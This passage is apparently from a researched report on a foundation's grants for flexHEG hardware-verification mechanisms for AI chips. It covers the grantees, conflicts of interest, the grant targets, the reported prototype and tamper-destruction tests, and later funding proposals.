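| TamperSec | Hardware security for AI verification and model weight protection | $274,000 | $324,000 | $598,000 |
| Ulyssean | AI verification and security tools | $92,000 | $246,000 | $338,000 |

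TamperSec's new grant was larger than its 2024 grant of $461,000. But the two companies' combined $936,000 was only about 1.5% of the round, and Moskovitz was to pay most of it. The word flexHEG appears in neither entry. Amodo, Earendil and Saturn Data do not appear in either year's main round. They may have stopped the work, found money elsewhere or applied without success.

### Overlapping roles

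FlexHEG was a new idea in a small field, and several people were involved in more than one part of it. SFF's 2024 call gave a contact address beginning with "nora" but no surname. This was probably Nora Ammann, since she had just co-written the interim report that applicants were encouraged to read. If so, she was helping with a privately funded round while working at ARIA, which made her a personal link between the two sources of money.

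Critch helped set up SFF with Tallinn's support, co-developed the S-Process and takes part in the Initiative Committee's discussions. In Part I of the 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues thank him and Lagerros, whose work the committee had funded. Researchers often thank people just for commenting on a draft, so this is evidence that Critch and Lagerros were in contact with the researchers, but not that they influenced any grant.

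Lightcone is also connected to SFF through its head, Oliver Habryka, who said in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Austin Chen, that he had built the S-Process. But Lightcone's flexHEG money came through the Initiative Committee, so the S-Process did not set the amount. Habryka described SFF as too cautious, with a small board that had strong opinions about which grants to allow.

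Two of the three Funders were also connected, because Tallinn co-founded FLI. Mallah, one of the Recommenders, had been FLI's director of AI projects. SFF gave no affiliation for him, and it is unclear whether he still worked at FLI during the round. A Recommender's link to a donor is less worrying than a link to an applicant would be, because Recommenders are supposed to act on the donors' behalf and the Funders decide how much money each Recommender directs.

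Tallinn has also supported the researchers' employers. In its main rounds, SFF recommended that he give the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy $183,000 in 2024 and $572,000 in 2025, including $300,000 that depended on matching donations. It also recommended $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025. The institute employed Onni Aarne and also held the ARIA contract, so it received both public and private money. But Tallinn's grants were for general support, and nothing links them to the flexHEG reports.

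In SFF's second round of 2021, Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest before the first meeting and then voted on how to treat them. Recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but they had to stay out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant. The protection was limited because another Recommender could still fund the same applicant. SFF did not state any conflict rule in its announcement of the flexHEG grants or its description of the Initiative Committee, so it is unknown whether the 2021 rules, or any others, applied to either.

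## What the grantees were asked to build and what they produced

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set the project's first deadline. It said that a concentrated research effort could produce compelling, documented prototypes of the chips by the end of 2025, and expressed the hope that this would make chipmakers more willing to build the technology and governments more willing to require it.

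They measured progress by technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in use). A tamper-detecting mesh, for example, would be at TRL 2 as a worked-out idea and at TRL 4 once it had detected a drill in a laboratory test. It would reach TRL 6 when a prototype protected a working GPU under realistic conditions, and TRL 7 when a prototype did so in a running data centre. In the memo, they placed the existing mechanisms between TRL 2 and 6, and wanted all of them at 7 or above.

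SFF asked for nearly as much in its 2024 call. Grantees would typically take components from TRL 2–4 to TRL 6–7 and build prototypes within 12 months of the awards, so this deadline also fell around the end of 2025.

Applicants could design a component on paper, try to break someone else's, or challenge the assumptions behind flexHEG, and they did not have to build anything. A well-argued finding that some part would not work could therefore have met the terms of a grant.

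### The grant conditions

Each applicant had to state what would count as finishing the project and when they expected to finish. SFF gave two examples. A team could build a prototype that met criteria set at the start, then release a video of it working, an account of how it was built, and all the software and circuit designs. Or it could publish a detailed design, or a critique of an existing one. If a promising application was vague about success, SFF might ask for firmer criteria before paying.

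SFF left those criteria out of its announcement of the grants. It described seven of the nine as "general support", and the other two, both to Earendil, as general support of a named project. Outsiders can therefore compare the grantees' work with the targets in the call, but not with what each grantee promised.

Grantees had to release their work under open licences by default, so that anyone could inspect and reuse it. SFF allowed exceptions, notably for tamper-evidence designs that might stop working if attackers could study them. Such secrecy is awkward for flexHEG, because rival states are supposed to trust the device by auditing it. The states could inspect a secret design in confidence, but each would then know enough to plan an attack on the device.

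SFF was also open to giving an additional award for finishing by agreed dates, and it asked applicants how they could use extra money to deliver sooner.

### The first prototypes

Work on hardware had begun before the call. In their interim report of August 2024, Petrie and colleagues mentioned an ongoing effort to build and test a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts, with open-source hardware and software. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. That price ruled out an H100, which alone cost several times as much. The device was not meant to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and colleagues wanted to give other researchers something to improve on and to have something concrete to discuss with interest groups.

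They did not name the builders when they described it. The most likely candidates are Saturn Data, Lightcone Infrastructure and Jacob Lagerros, who all received money from SFF's Initiative Committee in 2024 for flexHEG prototyping. The committee may well have chosen people who were already at work, but the money could also have come after August.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay from early 2026, mentions a successful demonstration of an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024. This may have been the same device. The essay dates SFF's flexHEG funding to the same month, so the dedicated round is very unlikely to have paid for the prototype. It doesn't describe the team or the test, so the successful demonstration could have been anything from a signed statement appearing on a screen to an enclosure surviving an attack.

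None of the three prototyping recipients appears to have published designs or test results under its own name. The grant entries do not show how the recipients divided the work or which of the memo's four layers each was building.

### Amodo, Earendil and TamperSec

Amodo Design, an engineering company with offices in Sheffield and London, received the largest single grant of the round. SFF did not specify which part of flexHEG the grant was for, and Amodo does not appear to have published test results from it. The company was still working on verification more than a year and a half later. In *AI Verification*, a job advertisement online in July 2026, it described making proofs of concept for basic verification mechanisms, running prototypes of full verification systems, and advising governments and AI developers. Its stated goal was to make sure that somebody builds the mechanisms, even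 if another organisation makes the final version.

Amodo comes closest of all the grantees to describing work on a whole system. But the advertisement does not mention flexHEG, and a "verification system" need not involve a sealed chip. It could equally be equipment that monitors a data centre's network from outside the servers.

Earendil does not appear to have published anything about its Standards Infrastructure Project. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the company is developing hardware that destroys itself instantly and irreversibly when someone tampers with it, which would fit its Security Layers Project.

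The most detailed test results connected with the round concern this approach. They come from BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the written version of a talk at a security conference that August. The speaker, a hardware developer named Mehmet, thanked SFF, the Good Forever Foundation and the wider flexHEG community. He did not mention Earendil, but no other grantee is known to be working on self-destruction, so the talk probably describes Earendil's project.

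Mehmet argues for destroying the chip because erasing its keys may not be enough. An attacker with unlimited time could still study the chip's circuits to copy them, or alter the chip and put it back into service. A charge and a tamper sensor fitted at the factory would also protect chips in transit, a weak point that Petrie and colleagues had acknowledged in 2024.

The memo had suggested nanothermite, but Mehmet tried ordinary commercial detonators, which cost about $9 each and need no special manufacturing. Licensed explosives specialists handled the tests on Nvidia P100s, data-centre GPUs first sold in 2016.

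BSides Las Vegas lists eight tests. Six used a detonator alone. The chip was pulverised in two of these and came loose in another, and in the other three it survived or the result was unclear. The two tests with other explosives both destroyed the chip. Of the two detonator tests that pulverised the chip, one required burying the assembly in sand, which is no use in a server. The other used a modified heatsink, as Mehmet recommends, and is the only listed test of that arrangement.

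Mehmet called the method reliable and suitable for immediate deployment, but one success shows only that it can work, not that it works every time. No tamper sensor set off the charges, so the tests covered the response to an attack but not its detection. His list of remaining work includes a container that would let people ship and handle the devices without a special licence. SFF had asked for a way of disabling chips that introduced no significant new safety hazard, and the method does not meet that requirement until such a container exists.

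TamperSec works on the enclosure. In a hiring post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h described a casing with layers of sensors and conductive traces, intended to stop attackers from extracting secrets or altering an AI chip at the scale of nanometres. Attackers can make such alterations with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that can cut and redraw individual wires on a chip. He wrote in a separate comment that the most common type is precise to about seven nanometres at best. An attacker with that precision might disconnect a security circuit inside the chip without touching anything else, so a mechanism on the chip also needs protection around it.

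The enclosure was probably unfinished, because the post was advertising for engineers to design the sensors, though it describes the product in the present tense. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, TamperSec's components can be fitted to existing servers. This would avoid the years-long wait for new chip designs that Petrie and Aarne described in 2025. TamperSec does not appear to have published results on the two hardest questions about an enclosure, which are how well it resists a skilled attacker and whether a modern GPU stays cool inside it.

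### The universities

SFF did not name the researchers or components funded by its grants to the University of Southern California, Oregon State University, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. University groups usually report such work in hardware security papers, which may describe a sensor or a processor without using the word flexHEG. Matching papers to these grants would require checking their funding acknowledgments. An assessment of the companies alone therefore leaves out about a quarter of what the donors funded in the round.

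The small grants to Mila and the Center for AI Safety could each pay for a short study or a meeting, but probably not for hardware.

### How the results compare with the targets

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete flexHEG, with all its parts working together, by the end of 2025. In early 2026, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* stated that there were no active flexHEG projects and that progress seemed to have stalled. It attributed this to high costs and the lack of revenue or other incentives to adopt the hardware.

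The essay draws on answers from Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing, whom Mehmet also thanked for supporting the detonator tests, so it is probably well informed. But it also lists TamperSec and Earendil as companies working on better hardware, so the statement about inactive projects makes sense only if it refers to attempts to build the whole system. Amodo's later advertisement suggests that some work on complete systems had resumed by mid-2026 or had continued under another name.

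The detonator tests amount to about TRL 4, since they took place under controlled conditions without the rest of the system attached. The other components are harder to rate without published tests. TamperSec's lack of published tests is especially hard to interpret, because SFF's exception for tamper-evidence designs may allow the company to keep its best work private. On the public evidence, the grantees missed TRL 6–7, though one or two components may be further along than that evidence shows.

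The essay also roughly estimates how far the whole field had advanced. It takes the 2024 CNAS forecast of four to eight years for fully tamper-proof hardware and subtracts about one year for progress since then, giving three to seven years from early 2026. Two years had passed since the forecast, so if the estimate is right, the work was going at about half the expected speed. One explanation in the essay is that CNAS seems to have assumed chip companies would lead the development, and for tamper-proofing they had not. But the one-year figure is little more than a guess, and the essay calls it very uncertain, partly because little is public about how secure the TamperSec and Earendil devices are.

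### Later plans to build it

Two later funding plans allowed more time. The first was the *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. It was open until 6 June 2025 and covered any modification to AI hardware or its software that makes the hardware's use easier to verify. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million.

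FlexHEG was one of the call's five priorities. Longview was considering giving $2 million to $10 million in seed money to a focused research organisation, a body with full-time staff that works on a single technical problem for a limited time. It would aim to produce working flexHEGs within two to three years. The range for the whole call was also $2 million to $10 million, so the new organisation could have taken most of the money. The organisation had probably not started by early 2026, if the essay was right that no flexHEG projects were active.

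In the rest of the call, Longview favoured simpler devices that could work with existing Nvidia chips. One would estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer signals from servers in known places. An early prototype already existed, and Longview wanted a version accurate to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres, enough to tell most countries apart. Another would limit how fast data can leave a machine, so that a thief would need far longer to copy a model's weights.

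Longview Philanthropy also set a lower security standard than the memo. It thought that stopping a rival state that did not mind being caught was probably impossible. It concentrated on adversaries who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Seals, cameras and inspections, as well as the device itself, might deter them. The flexHEG reports had already moved towards this standard by accepting that early devices would need inspections. Longview also offered to pay independent teams to attack new hardware and show the results to non-specialists. Such tests would supply the evidence that is missing for the enclosures.

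The second plan was a public research programme, which Ammann and davidad proposed in their August 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP). The essay mostly uses the phrase "hardware-enabled verification", but its components are those of flexHEG, and it refers readers to the three-part report by name. Ammann and davidad wanted about $30 million over three years. The first stage would produce a mature prototype at TRL 5–6, and engineers would then work with chipmakers on a version that industry could adopt.

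SFF had asked for a higher level within 12 months and distributed about a seventh as much money in its round. Judged by this later plan, the 2024 targets were unrealistic.

Ammann and davidad warned that a disconnected collection of academic grants would be slow and scattered, and would have too little to do with the most advanced chips. They preferred either a single research organisation or a DARPA-style programme in which competing teams work towards a common goal. The SFF round went mostly to companies but was similarly scattered, and SFF promised only a "light-touch community" to connect the grantees. The builders did meet at a flexHEG workshop in Berkeley in 2025, where davidad spoke.

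*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design for off-switches, which are also one of Petrie's current projects. Thousands of small security blocks inside each chip would separately check that the chip still had permission to run. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, whereas a single guarantee processor gives an attacker one main target. Several parties could still share the power to grant permission, as in flexHEG. But the blocks have to be built into the chip from the start, so this approach depends on the chipmakers and cannot protect accelerators already in use.
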